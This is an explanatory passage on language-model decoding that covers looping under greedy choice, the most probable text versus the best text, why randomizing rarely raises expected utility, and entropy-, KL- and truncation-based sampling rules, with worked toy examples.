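Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, so they have many chances to repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy choice) to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30 consecutive words or word pieces at least 20 times.

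| Model | Responses that loop under greedy choice |
|---|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and was more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems, because they often found the answer and then kept generating statements that they were about to present it.

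The last three rows are the most informative, because the two OpenThinker3 models learned from reasoning that QwQ-32B had written. If they had learned their teacher's probabilities exactly, they would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of loops. They trained small networks on an artificial task to demonstrate two ways such errors can cause loops.

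In the task, a starting point leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at a goal. The network is given a list of connections and must write out a walk to the goal. In the first version, each step of the training walks moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A network that had learned these probabilities would go straight to the goal under greedy choice, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. But the right path at the junction is hard to identify, and a network that cannot tell the five paths apart does best in training by giving each a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, while the jump back keeps its 0.3. Under greedy choice, the walk then returns to the start, reaches the same junction and jumps back again. The trained network reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. When the paths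 were shorter, the network learned to identify the right one, and its greedy accuracy was almost perfect.

In the second version, each training walk picks a path at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The ideal probability at the junction is 0.2 for each path. The network learned probabilities close to this, but gave some paths slightly more than others, and these tended to be the same paths each time it came back. Under greedy choice, it made an average of 11.84 visits to its most visited path and reached the goal in 44.43% of tests. At the higher temperatures, it made about two visits to its most visited path and reached the goal in about 99% of tests.

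Pipis and colleagues also attribute the second kind of loop to errors in learning, but greedy choice is at least as much a cause. If a network gave every path a probability of exactly 0.2, any fixed way of breaking the tie would pick the same path every time. To search by elimination, a rule needs either some randomness or probabilities that fall for options already tried. When the researchers changed the training walks to make visited paths less likely, greedy accuracy rose to 100%.

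Raising the temperature helps with both kinds of loop, but it doesn't fix the error behind the first kind, because the network still gives the right path too little probability. In a variant of the first version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner's would average 24.6. Only 72.25% of the network's walks reached the goal within the length limit, compared with nearly all of the teacher's. In the second version, where the error was small, the walks were about the right length (29.6 steps against 29.9), so raising the temperature was an adequate remedy.

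It is harder to show that real models loop for these reasons. Pipis and colleagues cut off a response from OpenThinker3-1.5B at the point where it had begun to loop, then had both the student and the teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained an insight the problem required. This fits the first explanation, that the useful next step has too little probability, but it is a single example.

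Closed models loop much less. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. At their default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7% when they reasoned first, while one open model looped on 62%. Neither closed model looped on the 2025 AIME problems. These models date from 2025 and their default settings are not greedy, so the figures don't show how today's best models would behave if they always took the most probable token. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results in mathematics and reasoning. A blog post by Vincent Schmalbach reports that two later Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature a developer requests,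 so developers cannot use it to make these models greedy.

### The best token and the best text

Greedy choice can also miss the most probable text when nothing repeats. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is *x*, *y* or *z* with equal probability, so A*x*, A*y* and A*z* each have probability 0.2. After B, the second token is *w* with probability 0.9, so B*w* has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy choice picks A first, so it produces a text with probability 0.2 and misses B*w*.

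Whether this is a mistake depends on what "correct" applies to. If the utility is 1 for getting the whole text right and 0 otherwise, B*w* is the best choice. If each correct token earns 1, the best choice is neither of these:

| Text chosen | Probability that the whole text is right | Expected number of right tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| A*x* (greedy) | 0.20 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80 |
| B*w* | 0.36 | 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76 |
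| A*w* | 0 | 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 |

A*w* combines the most probable first token with the most probable second token, but this text never occurs. Rewarding tokens separately can thus favour a combination that makes no sense. Greedy choice avoids that error because it picks the second token given the first, but it is optimal for neither goal.

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, imagine asking a model trained before Joe Biden became president for the shortest first name of any US president. The most probable first token is "Ja", so greedy choice produces "James". The most probable whole answer is "John", and the right one is "Joe". A better search would find "John", but the model would need better information about the world to produce "Joe".

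### Different goals need different rules

Trauger and Tewari turn this kind of example into a general theory. They measure correctness with the N-gram Hamming loss, which slides a window of *N* tokens along the generated text and the true text and counts the positions where the two windows differ. When *N* = 1, the loss is the number of wrong tokens. When *N* equals the length *L* of the text, there is only one window, so the loss is 0 if the whole text is right and 1 otherwise. Intermediate values of *N* give losses that resemble the scores researchers use for translations and summaries, which compare short runs of words.

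The expected loss at each position is 1 minus the probability that the window there is right. The optimal text is therefore the one with the largest sum

g(*y*) = Σ P(the true text has *y*ᵢ … *y*ᵢ₊ₙ₋₁ at position *i*), summed over all positions, where n = *N*

In the example above, this gives A*w* for *N* = 1 and B*w* for *N* = 2.

Finding the most probable text can take impossibly long. Trauger and Tewari consider a distribution in which every token is equally probable after every prefix, and an algorithm that can learn about it only by asking for next-token probabilities. If the algorithm leaves two continuations of some prefix unchecked, one of them might be slightly more probable than the rest, and the most probable text might include it. To be certain, the algorithm has to check about *V*^*L* probabilities, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *L* is the length of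 the text in tokens. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a text only 20 tokens long, that is about 10^94. This is the worst case, and a search can be much faster when the probabilities are more uneven.

A practical compromise is to look a few tokens ahead. The rule finds the most probable continuation of length *K* and keeps its first token or first few tokens. Greedy choice is the case *K* = 1. If there are no ties, such a rule is optimal exactly when the best text also looks best at each of these shorter views. Looking further ahead can make the result worse. In an example adapted from one of Trauger and Tewari's constructions, the possible texts are 000, with probability 0.408, 011 with 0.102, 110 with 0.240 and 111 with 0.250. Greedy choice starts with 0, because 0.408 + 0.102 = 0.51, and goes on to find 000, the most probable text. A rule that looks two tokens ahead compares 0.408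 for 00 with 0.49 for 11, starts with 1, and ends with 111, which has probability only 0.250.

To see how often such rules fail, Trauger and Tewari generated random Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. They used vocabularies of two to eight tokens and texts of two to eight tokens, with 200 chains for each setting, and found the best text by trying every possible one (up to 8^8, or about 16.8 million). When the loss was the number of wrong tokens, rules that committed to one token at a time missed the best text about 10% of the time even under the most favourable conditions, which were short texts and very uneven probabilities. These rules did better when the goal was to get the whole text right. We can't apply these rates to language, which has far more tokens and much longer dependencies, but they show that greedy choice also fails outside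 contrived cases.

Randomness can never improve correctness on average. A random rule's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of the texts it might produce, so it can't be lower than that of the best text. In the example, sampling gets the whole text right with probability 3 × 0.2² + 0.36² + 0.04² ≈ 0.25, while always choosing B*w* does so with probability 0.36.

The conclusion is reversed if the goal is instead to imitate the distribution of text. Trauger and Tewari measure imitation by log loss on whole texts, which is calculated from the probability that the decoding rule would produce the text people wrote. A deterministic rule gives every text but one a probability of 0, so its expected loss is infinite if people might write more than one text. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the distribution exactly and has the lowest possible loss. Any other temperature is worse,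 except when all the possible tokens are equally likely or only one is possible. As the temperature approaches 0, the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the temperature.

So no rule can be best at both, except in such trivial cases. Even with a perfect model, the decoding rule for a user who wants a fact should differ from the rule for a user who wants a sample of how people write.

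### When the most probable text is empty

Searching for the most probable complete text avoids greedy choice's limit of looking only one step ahead, but it can make the results much worse. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found that for 51.8% of the sentences they tested, their machine translation model gave the highest probability to an empty translation.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the search to larger models and found the exact optimum for models with 7 billion parameters, despite the discouraging worst case. Adding a token can never make a text more probable, so the search can abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete text found so far.

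| Model | Inputs whose most probable output is empty |
|---|---:|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions) | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B trained for chat) | 7.7% |

Some of the other outputs were useless too. LLaMA often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco often copied part of it.

An empty reply can be more probable than a particular good reply, because the many possible good replies share the probability between them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to ending its reply immediately and 0.9 to each token of a good 100-token reply. The good reply as a whole has probability 0.9^100, about 1 in 38,000, so the empty reply is more probable. Greedy choice would avoid this mistake, because at the first step it compares 0.9 for the good reply's first token with 0.0001 for ending.

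Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. If even one example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is far more probable than any good abstract, so a model that has learned the data perfectly will rank a bad output first. Sampling from the same model would produce a bad output once in a trillion times.

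It is unclear how far the finding holds for current models. The lower figures for Alpaca and Guanaco suggest that training on complete replies makes empty outputs less of a problem, and current models have had far more of this training. But the argument about perfect models does not depend on size or quality, and it is strongest for long, open-ended replies, where there are the most good texts. The defect also seems superficial. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results from the translation model and a story-writing model were almost always fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed a full sentence.

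### Where greedy choice works

Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. Greedy choice also works best on such prompts, and for some of them it is provably optimal. Suppose one complete text has a probability above one half, as "42" should after "17 + 25 =". Every beginning of that text is at least as probable as the whole, so each token has a probability above one half given the ones before it. Greedy choice therefore produces this text. It is the most probable text, and each window of its tokens is the most probable at its position, so it is optimal for every version of the N-gram Hamming loss.

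Greedy choice can also filter out scattered errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which every word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Sampling would produce about ten misspellings per story, and only one story in 38,000 would have none. Greedy choice would produce no misspellings, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one.

Experiments on real tasks support choosing probable text when the model's training matches the task. Josifoski and colleagues compared decoding rules on several tasks, such as extracting facts from a sentence in a fixed format. When the test data resembled the training data and the goal was the same, more probable outputs were also better, and the choice of decoding rule made little difference. They recommend beam search in that situation. When the model had a goal it wasn't trained for, such as avoiding toxic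 language, they found it more effective to combine the model's probabilities with a separate estimate of utility.

These results require a task to have only one right text, or nearly one, and a single right answer is not enough. Every AIME problem has exactly one answer, but a reasoning model can reach it by many routes and has to choose thousands of tokens first. The loops that Pipis and colleagues recorded occurred during this reasoning.

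## Whether choosing words at random can be optimal

People don't write in loops, so a loop is a poor result by almost any standard. *The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* therefore considers a different outcome, text that "looks natural" in the long run. Such text should have no loops, be somewhat unpredictable to its readers, and contain each sequence of three tokens about as often as real text does. To produce it, the chapter proposes drawing each token at random, with the probability the model gives it. In one sample, the toy model moves from conditions of work to scientific advancement, freedom of movement and the presumption of innocence without looping.

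The chapter describes this reasoning as heuristic. It doesn't properly list the options, outcomes or utilities, and it leaves the derivation from expected utility as an exercise. The exercise is hard because, in the standard theory, a random choice is never better than the best single option.

### Why randomising does not raise expected utility

Suppose a rule chooses option *a* with probability *q*(*a*), and let *M* be the highest expected utility of any option. The rule's expected utility is

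EU(*q*) = Σ *q*(*a*) × EU(*a*) ≤ *M* × Σ *q*(*a*) = *M*, summed over all options *a*

The two sides are equal only if the rule never chooses an option that falls short of *M*. *Randomized Strategies* (LaValle, 2020) gives the same argument in terms of costs and adds that choosing at random among options that tie for best is neither better nor worse than always choosing one of them. In the mushroom example, sampling from the next-token distribution has an expected utility of 0.45 × (−9.1) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.8 ≈ −3.9, while always choosing "I" has an expected utility of 0.8.

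The proof also applies when the options are whole texts. The expected utility of sampling is then the average utility of the texts it might produce, so at least one of those texts has a utility at least that high. This holds for any fixed utility over texts. Trauger and Tewari's finding that randomness never improves correctness on average is a special case.

Sampling also has no advantage over always printing the best text when the aim is naturalness, if naturalness is a property of a single text. Suppose a text's utility falls as its three-token frequencies get further from those of the Universal Declaration, and also falls if the text contains loops. The Declaration then has the highest possible utility, so a program that always prints it does better than one that samples. A designer could add a term for originality, but some original text would then score highest, and a program that always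 printed that text would do at least as well as sampling.

According to *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019), this argument assumes that the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the options, and that the way the chooser selects an option doesn't affect how it turns out. It also assumes that the chooser has probabilities for the relevant facts, and enough time and memory to find the best option and carry it out. Anyone who argues for sampling has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

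### A rule that cannot remember

The assumption about memory fails for the course's toy model, because a deterministic rule that uses only the last two tokens cannot reproduce the Declaration.

Suppose that after a certain pair of words, real text has *x* 70% of the time and *y* 30% of the time, and that the pair occurs ten times in a generated text. Let the loss be the gap between *x*'s share and 0.7. A deterministic rule that depends only on the pair always writes the same word after it, so its gap is at least 0.3. Sampling has an average gap of about 0.11. A rule that took its earlier choices into account would write *x* seven times and *y* three times, leaving no gap. Choosing one of the memoryless deterministic rules at random would not help, because each text would still have only *x* or only *y* after the pair.

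Icard proves the general point with results from computer science and illustrates it with a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. At each sign there is a 0.1 chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1^*K*, because wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who forgets every earlier sign can't follow this plan. For that driver, the expected cost is 28.1 for always stopping, 70 for never stopping, and 27.4 for driving through each sign with probability 0.1.

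This supplies most of the derivation that the course left as an exercise. If the outcome is the long-run frequency of three-token sequences and the rule can use only two tokens, sampling does better than any deterministic rule with the same memory. But current models condition on the whole prefix and could in principle keep track of what they have already written, so this argument from limited memory hardly applies to them within a single reply.

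### Variety across replies

Separate replies usually can't see one another. Suppose a user sends the same request for a café name three times, in three new conversations, and the model has three good names with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The user wants as many different names as possible. If *q* is the probability of a name, the probability that it appears at least once in *K* independent replies is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*, and the sum over all names is the expected number of different ones:

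| How the model chooses | Expected number of different names in three replies |
|---|---:|
| Always the most probable name | 1.00 |
| Sampling at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.86 |
| Sampling with equal probabilities | 2.11 |
| One reply that lists three names | 3.00 |

Sampling beats greedy choice here, but some other probabilities would be better to sample from than the model's own, and asking for a list is better still. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted version of this sum to choose single tokens when a program will draw several samples.

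A wish for variety thus justifies randomness when a model has to produce a batch of ideas separately, but not in an ordinary chat reply, because a person who asks one question gains nothing if somebody else would get different wording. Stories fall in between. One reader needs only one good story, but if thousands of people ask for a bedtime story and all get the same one, they will notice the repetition when they compare.

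### Aims that concern the whole distribution

A designer might care about the distribution of replies for its own sake. For example, a researcher who uses a model to simulate 1,000 survey respondents wants the simulated answers to vary as real people's do, even though no single answer is better than another. The value of a distribution is then not the average value of the texts, so the theorem does not apply.

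Some writers on AI alignment conclude that a target distribution can specify aims that a utility function cannot. This is correct if the utility function is over single texts. Suppose the target is 0.45 for "Yes", 0.35 for "No" and 0.20 for "I". Such a function makes this split optimal only if it assigns all three replies the same value, and then every other split between them is optimal too. But a utility function over distributions can single out the target, for example if it equals minus the distance from the target. A utility function over large collections of replies can too, though a program with a memory could maximize it without randomness by producing each reply the required number of times.

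Whether to aim for a particular distribution depends on the purpose. To get ten different suggestions, a designer can make the utility reward differences among them, and there is little reason to expect the distribution of web text to have the right amount of variety. The distribution is itself the aim when the purpose is to model faithfully how people write, as in the simulated survey and perhaps a large collection of stories. But a person who asks about a mushroom sees only one sampled answer and is unaffected by the others.

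### Opponents

Randomness also helps against an opponent who reacts to how a choice is made. In LaValle's example, two players repeatedly place pennies on a table, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a deterministic strategy loses every time once the opponent has worked it out, but a player who tosses the coin breaks even on average. Icard points out that such an opponent violates the assumption that how a choice is made doesn't affect the outcome. If the opponent doesn't react in this way, the theorem applies again, so a rock-paper-scissors player who believes the opponent is slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors should always play paper.

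Few chat replies face an opponent like this, but a generated password does. If the model gave everyone the same password, an attacker could get it by asking. Here too, all passwords would ideally be equally likely, but the model's distribution favours strings that look typical. The reader of a story is not such an opponent. A plot can surprise every new reader even if the program would write it again word for word, so the course's condition that text be "somewhat unpredictable" does not by itself require a random rule.

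*Decoding Game* (Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski, 2024) introduces an opponent to justify sampling in general. One player, the Strategist, chooses a distribution over next tokens. A second player, Nature, sees this distribution and then picks the true distribution of text, which may differ from the model's by at most ε in total variation distance. The Strategist tries to maximise the expected log-probability of the drawn token under the true distribution, and Nature tries to minimise it.

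In the mushroom example, the optimal strategy under Chen and colleagues' formula depends on ε. If ε is 0.05, the Strategist should always choose "Yes". If ε is 0.2, it should choose "Yes" with probability 0.59 and "No" with probability 0.41. It should never choose "I", because Nature could reduce the probability of "I" to zero, which would make the logarithm minus infinity. For larger vocabularies, the optimal strategy also drops the least probable tokens and, to a first approximation, rescales the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

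The proof is sound, but randomizing is optimal in this game because Nature is assumed to be hostile. If the Strategist had probabilities for the ways the model might be wrong, the theorem would apply again, and some single token would be at least as good as any mixture. No opponent chooses a model's errors, so the game describes extreme caution rather than ordinary uncertainty. The strategy also still aims at probable text, so it discards the best answer to the user's question.

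### Sampling as a shortcut

A more modest defence of sampling is that it produces good enough text with little computation. Sampling takes one pass, whereas finding the best text can take impossibly long. This works if acceptable texts together have most of the probability, as in Yoshida and colleagues' imagined scientific abstracts. Icard accepts this kind of reason, because he thinks someone who has to act without further thought should take the option that looks best, even if it involves tossing a coin. But he also quotes E. T. Jaynes, who held that every randomised method has a non-randomised alternative that gets better results from the same data but requires more thinking.

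Even as a shortcut, sampling doesn't need real randomness. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called a seed. If a service always used the same seed, it would give the same reply whenever it received the same prompt, and there would usually be no reason to expect that reply to be worse than a fresh draw. The shortcut is useful because it produces a typical text instead of the most probable one. A fixed seed would suit a single story or an ordinary chat reply, but a user who sent the same request for an idea in ten separate conversations would get the same idea ten times.

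Whether typical text is good enough depends on the question. Most story openings are acceptable if the model writes competently, but in the mushroom example typical text is "Yes" 45% of the time.

### Adding a reward for spread

Several recent papers derive sampling by changing what the decoding rule maximises. They treat the rule as choosing a distribution *q* over tokens, and they add a term for its entropy, H(*q*) = −Σ *q*(*a*) ln *q*(*a*). Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens share it equally. If *s*(*a*) is a token's score and λ is the weight on entropy, the quantity to maximise is

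J(*q*) = Σ *q*(*a*) *s*(*a*) + λ H(*q*)

The solution gives each token a probability proportional to exp(*s*(*a*)/λ). To prove this, let *Z* be the sum of exp(*s*(*a*)/λ) over all tokens, and let *q*\*(*a*) = exp(*s*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*. Then *s*(*a*) = λ ln *q*\*(*a*) + λ ln *Z*, and substituting this into J gives

J(*q*) = λ ln *Z* + λ Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*\*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

The last sum has the same form as the one in the proof about log loss, so it is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when *q* = *q*\*. The maximum is therefore λ ln *Z*, and *q*\* is the only distribution that reaches it.

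If the score is the log-probability that the model gives a token, *q*\* is proportional to *p*(*a*)^(1/λ), so λ is the temperature. Setting λ = 1 gives plain sampling. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 become about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11. As λ approaches 0, the rule becomes greedy choice.

The theorem on randomising still holds, because J is not an expected utility. J can be written as an average of *s*(*a*) − λ ln *q*(*a*), but then a token's value falls as the rule chooses it more often. The derivation leads to plain sampling only if a designer assumes that a token's score is the logarithm of the model's probability for it and that a unit of entropy is worth exactly as much as a unit of score, and it gives no reason for either assumption.

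### Top-k, nucleus sampling and the question of justification

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to other common decoding rules. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The paper derives both rules by maximising J under the constraint that every token outside the kept set has probability 0. In the mushroom example, top-k with *k* = 2 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 both give about 0.56 for "Yes", 0.44 for "No" and 0 for "I".

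A different penalty can discard tokens without such a constraint. A rule called sparsemax maximizes the expected score minus λ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities. For three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 2, it gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while the entropy version gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The entropy version never reduces a probability to 0, because the slope of entropy becomes infinite there.

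Ji, Tutunov and colleagues conclude that decoding rules are solutions to explicit optimisation problems rather than heuristics. For top-k and nucleus sampling, this mostly restates the rule, because the constraint already contains it. Any distribution that gives every token some probability maximises J when the score is the distribution's own logarithm and λ = 1. Showing that a rule maximises an objective is therefore no reason to use it unless there is an independent reason to want that objective maximised. Chen and colleagues had made a similar objection in 2024, warning against objectives obtained by reverse engineering. The framework is still useful for designing new rules, because the designer has to state which properties a distribution should have.

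Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025) derive the truncation itself in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*. They choose the distribution *q* that minimises the divergence from the model's distribution *p* plus a fixed penalty λ for each token kept. If the divergence is Kullback–Leibler (KL), Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)), then for a given set of *k* kept tokens with total probability *P*, the best *q* rescales their probabilities in proportion, and its divergence is −ln *P*. The rule therefore minimises −ln *P* + λ*k*, and for any *k* it should keep the most probable tokens.

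In the mushroom example, −ln *P* is 0.80 with one token, 0.22 with two and 0 with all three. Adding "No" lowers it by 0.58, and adding "I" lowers it by another 0.22. It is therefore best to keep two tokens if the penalty per token is 0.3, and all three if it is 0.1. The optimal *k* thus depends on the distribution, whereas standard top-k sampling uses a fixed *k*. But the penalty needs a justification, since a reader never sees how many tokens the rule could have chosen. Noarov and colleagues cite the intuition that true next-token distributions contain few tokens and that a model's small probabilities are mostly noise.

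Evidence for this intuition comes from measuring naturalness. Chen and colleagues gave several models the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and had them write up to 256 more. They counted how many texts contained the same phrase twice in a row and computed MAUVE, a score that compares a set of generated texts with human ones and approaches 1 when the two are alike.

| Text from | GPT-2 Medium: perplexity | GPT-2 Medium: texts with repetition | GPT-2 Medium: MAUVE | Llama-2-7B: perplexity | Llama-2-7B: texts with repetition | Llama-2-7B: MAUVE |
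|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy choice | 2.2 | 80.8% | 0.029 | 3.1 | 45.7% | 0.537 |
| Plain sampling | 48.6 | 0.04% | 0.848 | 44.5 | 1.6% | 0.813 |
| Nucleus sampling | 19.2 | 0.2% | 0.945 | 31.1 | 15.4% | 0.853 |
| People | 15.9 | 0.2% | n/a | 6.5 | 0.2% | n/a |

If a model had learned the true distribution, plain sampling would produce text with about the same perplexity as human text. The sampled text's perplexity was instead about three times that of human text for GPT-2 Medium and seven times for Llama-2-7B, so it contained improbable tokens too often. The course's toy model has a similar fault. Its sampled text sometimes turns into gibberish and later recovers, probably because one unusual draw creates a pair of tokens that rarely or never appears in the training text, which leaves the model little data to base its predictions on until chance produces a familiar pair.

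So if the aim is natural text and the model is imperfect, truncation can bring the output closer to that aim. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Chen and colleagues tuned nucleus sampling for the best MAUVE score, while plain sampling has nothing to tune. With Llama-2-7B, nucleus sampling also repeated phrases far more often than people do. These are older models that continue text, so the figures do not show how much truncation helps a current chat model.

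### Staying close to a reference distribution

In all these rules the score is the model's own probability, but it can be any utility. To keep the text natural as well, a designer can penalise distance from a reference distribution *r*, such as the model's next-token distribution. The quantity to maximise becomes

Σ *q*(*a*) *s*(*a*) − λ Σ *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*) / *r*(*a*))

This equals J with the score *s*(*a*) + λ ln *r*(*a*), so the earlier proof gives the solution directly: *q*(*a*) is proportional to *r*(*a*) × exp(*s*(*a*)/λ). The formula has the form of Bayes's theorem, with the reference as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence. In the mushroom example, with λ = 1, it gives:

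| Token | Reference probability | Expected utility | Reference × exp(utility) | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes" | 0.45 | −9.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| "No" | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| "I" | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.445 | 0.56 |

The probability of "Yes" falls almost to zero, and the expected utility rises from −3.9 to about 0.45, still well below the 0.8 from always choosing "I". A designer who trusted the utilities would therefore have no reason to sample instead. The formula also doesn't require sampling, since one could compute the new distribution and then choose its most probable token, "I".

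The result depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1, "I" gets a probability of more than 0.999, but with λ = 10, "Yes" still gets 0.24. Multiplying every utility by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10, so the scale of the utilities now matters, although it makes no difference to which word maximizes ordinary expected utility. The reference matters too, because the penalty preserves the patterns of the reference text even where they are bad for the user. If the model gave "I" a probability of only 0.001 and left "No" at 0.35, then with λ = 1 the new rule would make "No" about 157 times as likely as "I".

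Such a penalty makes most sense as protection against wrong utilities. When developers train a model to maximise the output of a reward model, they often subtract a penalty for distance from the model they started with, called the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why KL divergence suits this purpose. It is high whenever the new model often does something that the reference model almost never does, so keeping it small keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if they were unlikely under the reference model. For example, raising the probability of an event from one in a million to one half adds at least 6.2 nats of divergence.

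This protection depends on how good the reference is. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn. Regularisation is now returning for models that use tools, but this form limits how far the model drifts from the distribution that generated its training samples.

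The same penalty appears in a decoding rule for drawing several samples. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues combined it with a reward for covering good alternatives and tested the result on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. At a temperature of 0.9, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 53.0% with ordinary sampling to 71.6%, while top-k reached 56.2%. Some of the gain may come from sampling less randomly rather than from coverage. If the score is the log-probability and the reference is the model's own distribution, maximising the score minus the penalty, without the coverage reward, gives probabilities proportional to *p*^(1 + 1/λ), which is equivalent to lowering the temperature.

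### One token at a time or whole texts

These formulas apply to both single tokens and whole texts. The two versions always agree at temperature 1 but usually differ at other temperatures. In the earlier example, A*x*, A*y* and A*z* each have probability 0.2, B*w* has 0.36, and one other text that starts with B has 0.04. At a temperature of 0.5, adjusting the probabilities token by token gives A a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69 as the first token and B*w* a probability of 0.30 as the whole text. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole texts gives B*w* 0.52.

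Truncation has the same problem. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) distinguishes local normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens at every step, from global normalisation, which rescales once over all the remaining texts. If the rule keeps two tokens at each step, it removes one of the three continuations of A and neither continuation of B. The text still starts with A 60% of the time under local normalisation, but only 50% of the time under global normalisation, which accounts for the lost continuation. A rule that is optimal for each token can therefore be wrong for the whole text, even when the score is just probability.

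## When the value of a word depends on the words that follow

In the mushroom example so far, the first word has determined the whole reply. But a reply that begins with "Yes" can continue "but have an expert check it first", which leads to a very different outcome from "Yes" alone. A designer who has a utility for every complete reply therefore still has to work out the value of each word, given the text that may follow it.

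### Text as a sequence of decisions

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, model text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. The state is the prefix *s*, and the action is the next token *a*. The action's only effect is to append the token, which gives the new prefix *sa*. The reward is zero until a special token ends the text, and it is then the utility U of the complete text.

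A continuation policy, written π, is the rule that will choose all the tokens after the present one. The value of a token is the expected utility of choosing it, given a continuation policy. Since choosing *a* only turns *s* into *sa*, the value of the token is the same as the value V(*sa*) of the longer prefix. One can therefore compute values backwards from the ends of texts:

V(*s*) = U(*s*) if *s* is a complete text

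V(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × V(*sa*) otherwise, summed over all tokens *a*

If every later choice will be the best one available, the average becomes a maximum:

V\*(*s*) = max V\*(*sa*), over all tokens *a*

*Making decisions* calls the general method "averaging out and folding back". It represents the decision as a tree and works back from the ends of the branches to the first choice, taking averages where chance determines the next branch and keeping the best branch where the chooser does. Text has far too many branches for anyone to draw the whole tree.

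### What "Yes" is worth

Suppose that after "Yes" the model stops 70% of the time and adds "but have an expert check it first" the other 30%. "Yes" alone has an expected utility of −9.1. The longer reply has an expected utility of 0.8, because the user then asks an expert. With these probabilities, choosing "Yes" as the first word is worth 0.7 × (−9.1) + 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ −6.1. "No" and "I" are still worth 0 and 0.8.

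| Rule that chooses the words after "Yes" | Value of "Yes" | Best first word |
|---|---:|---|
| Greedy choice, which always stops | −9.1 | "I" |
| Sampling from the model | −6.1 | "I" |
| The best continuation | 0.8 | "Yes" or "I" |

Every row has the same user, mushroom and utilities, but "Yes" is the worst first word in two rows and ties for the best in the third. A token's value is therefore defined only relative to a policy for choosing the words that follow it.

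### Soft values

The recursion has another form for a designer who wants high utility but also wants the text to stay close to a reference distribution *r*. For a single choice, the highest possible total of expected utility minus the penalty for distance is λ times the logarithm of the sum of *r*(*a*) × exp(score/λ) over all options. Applying this at the last token and working backwards gives the soft value of a prefix:

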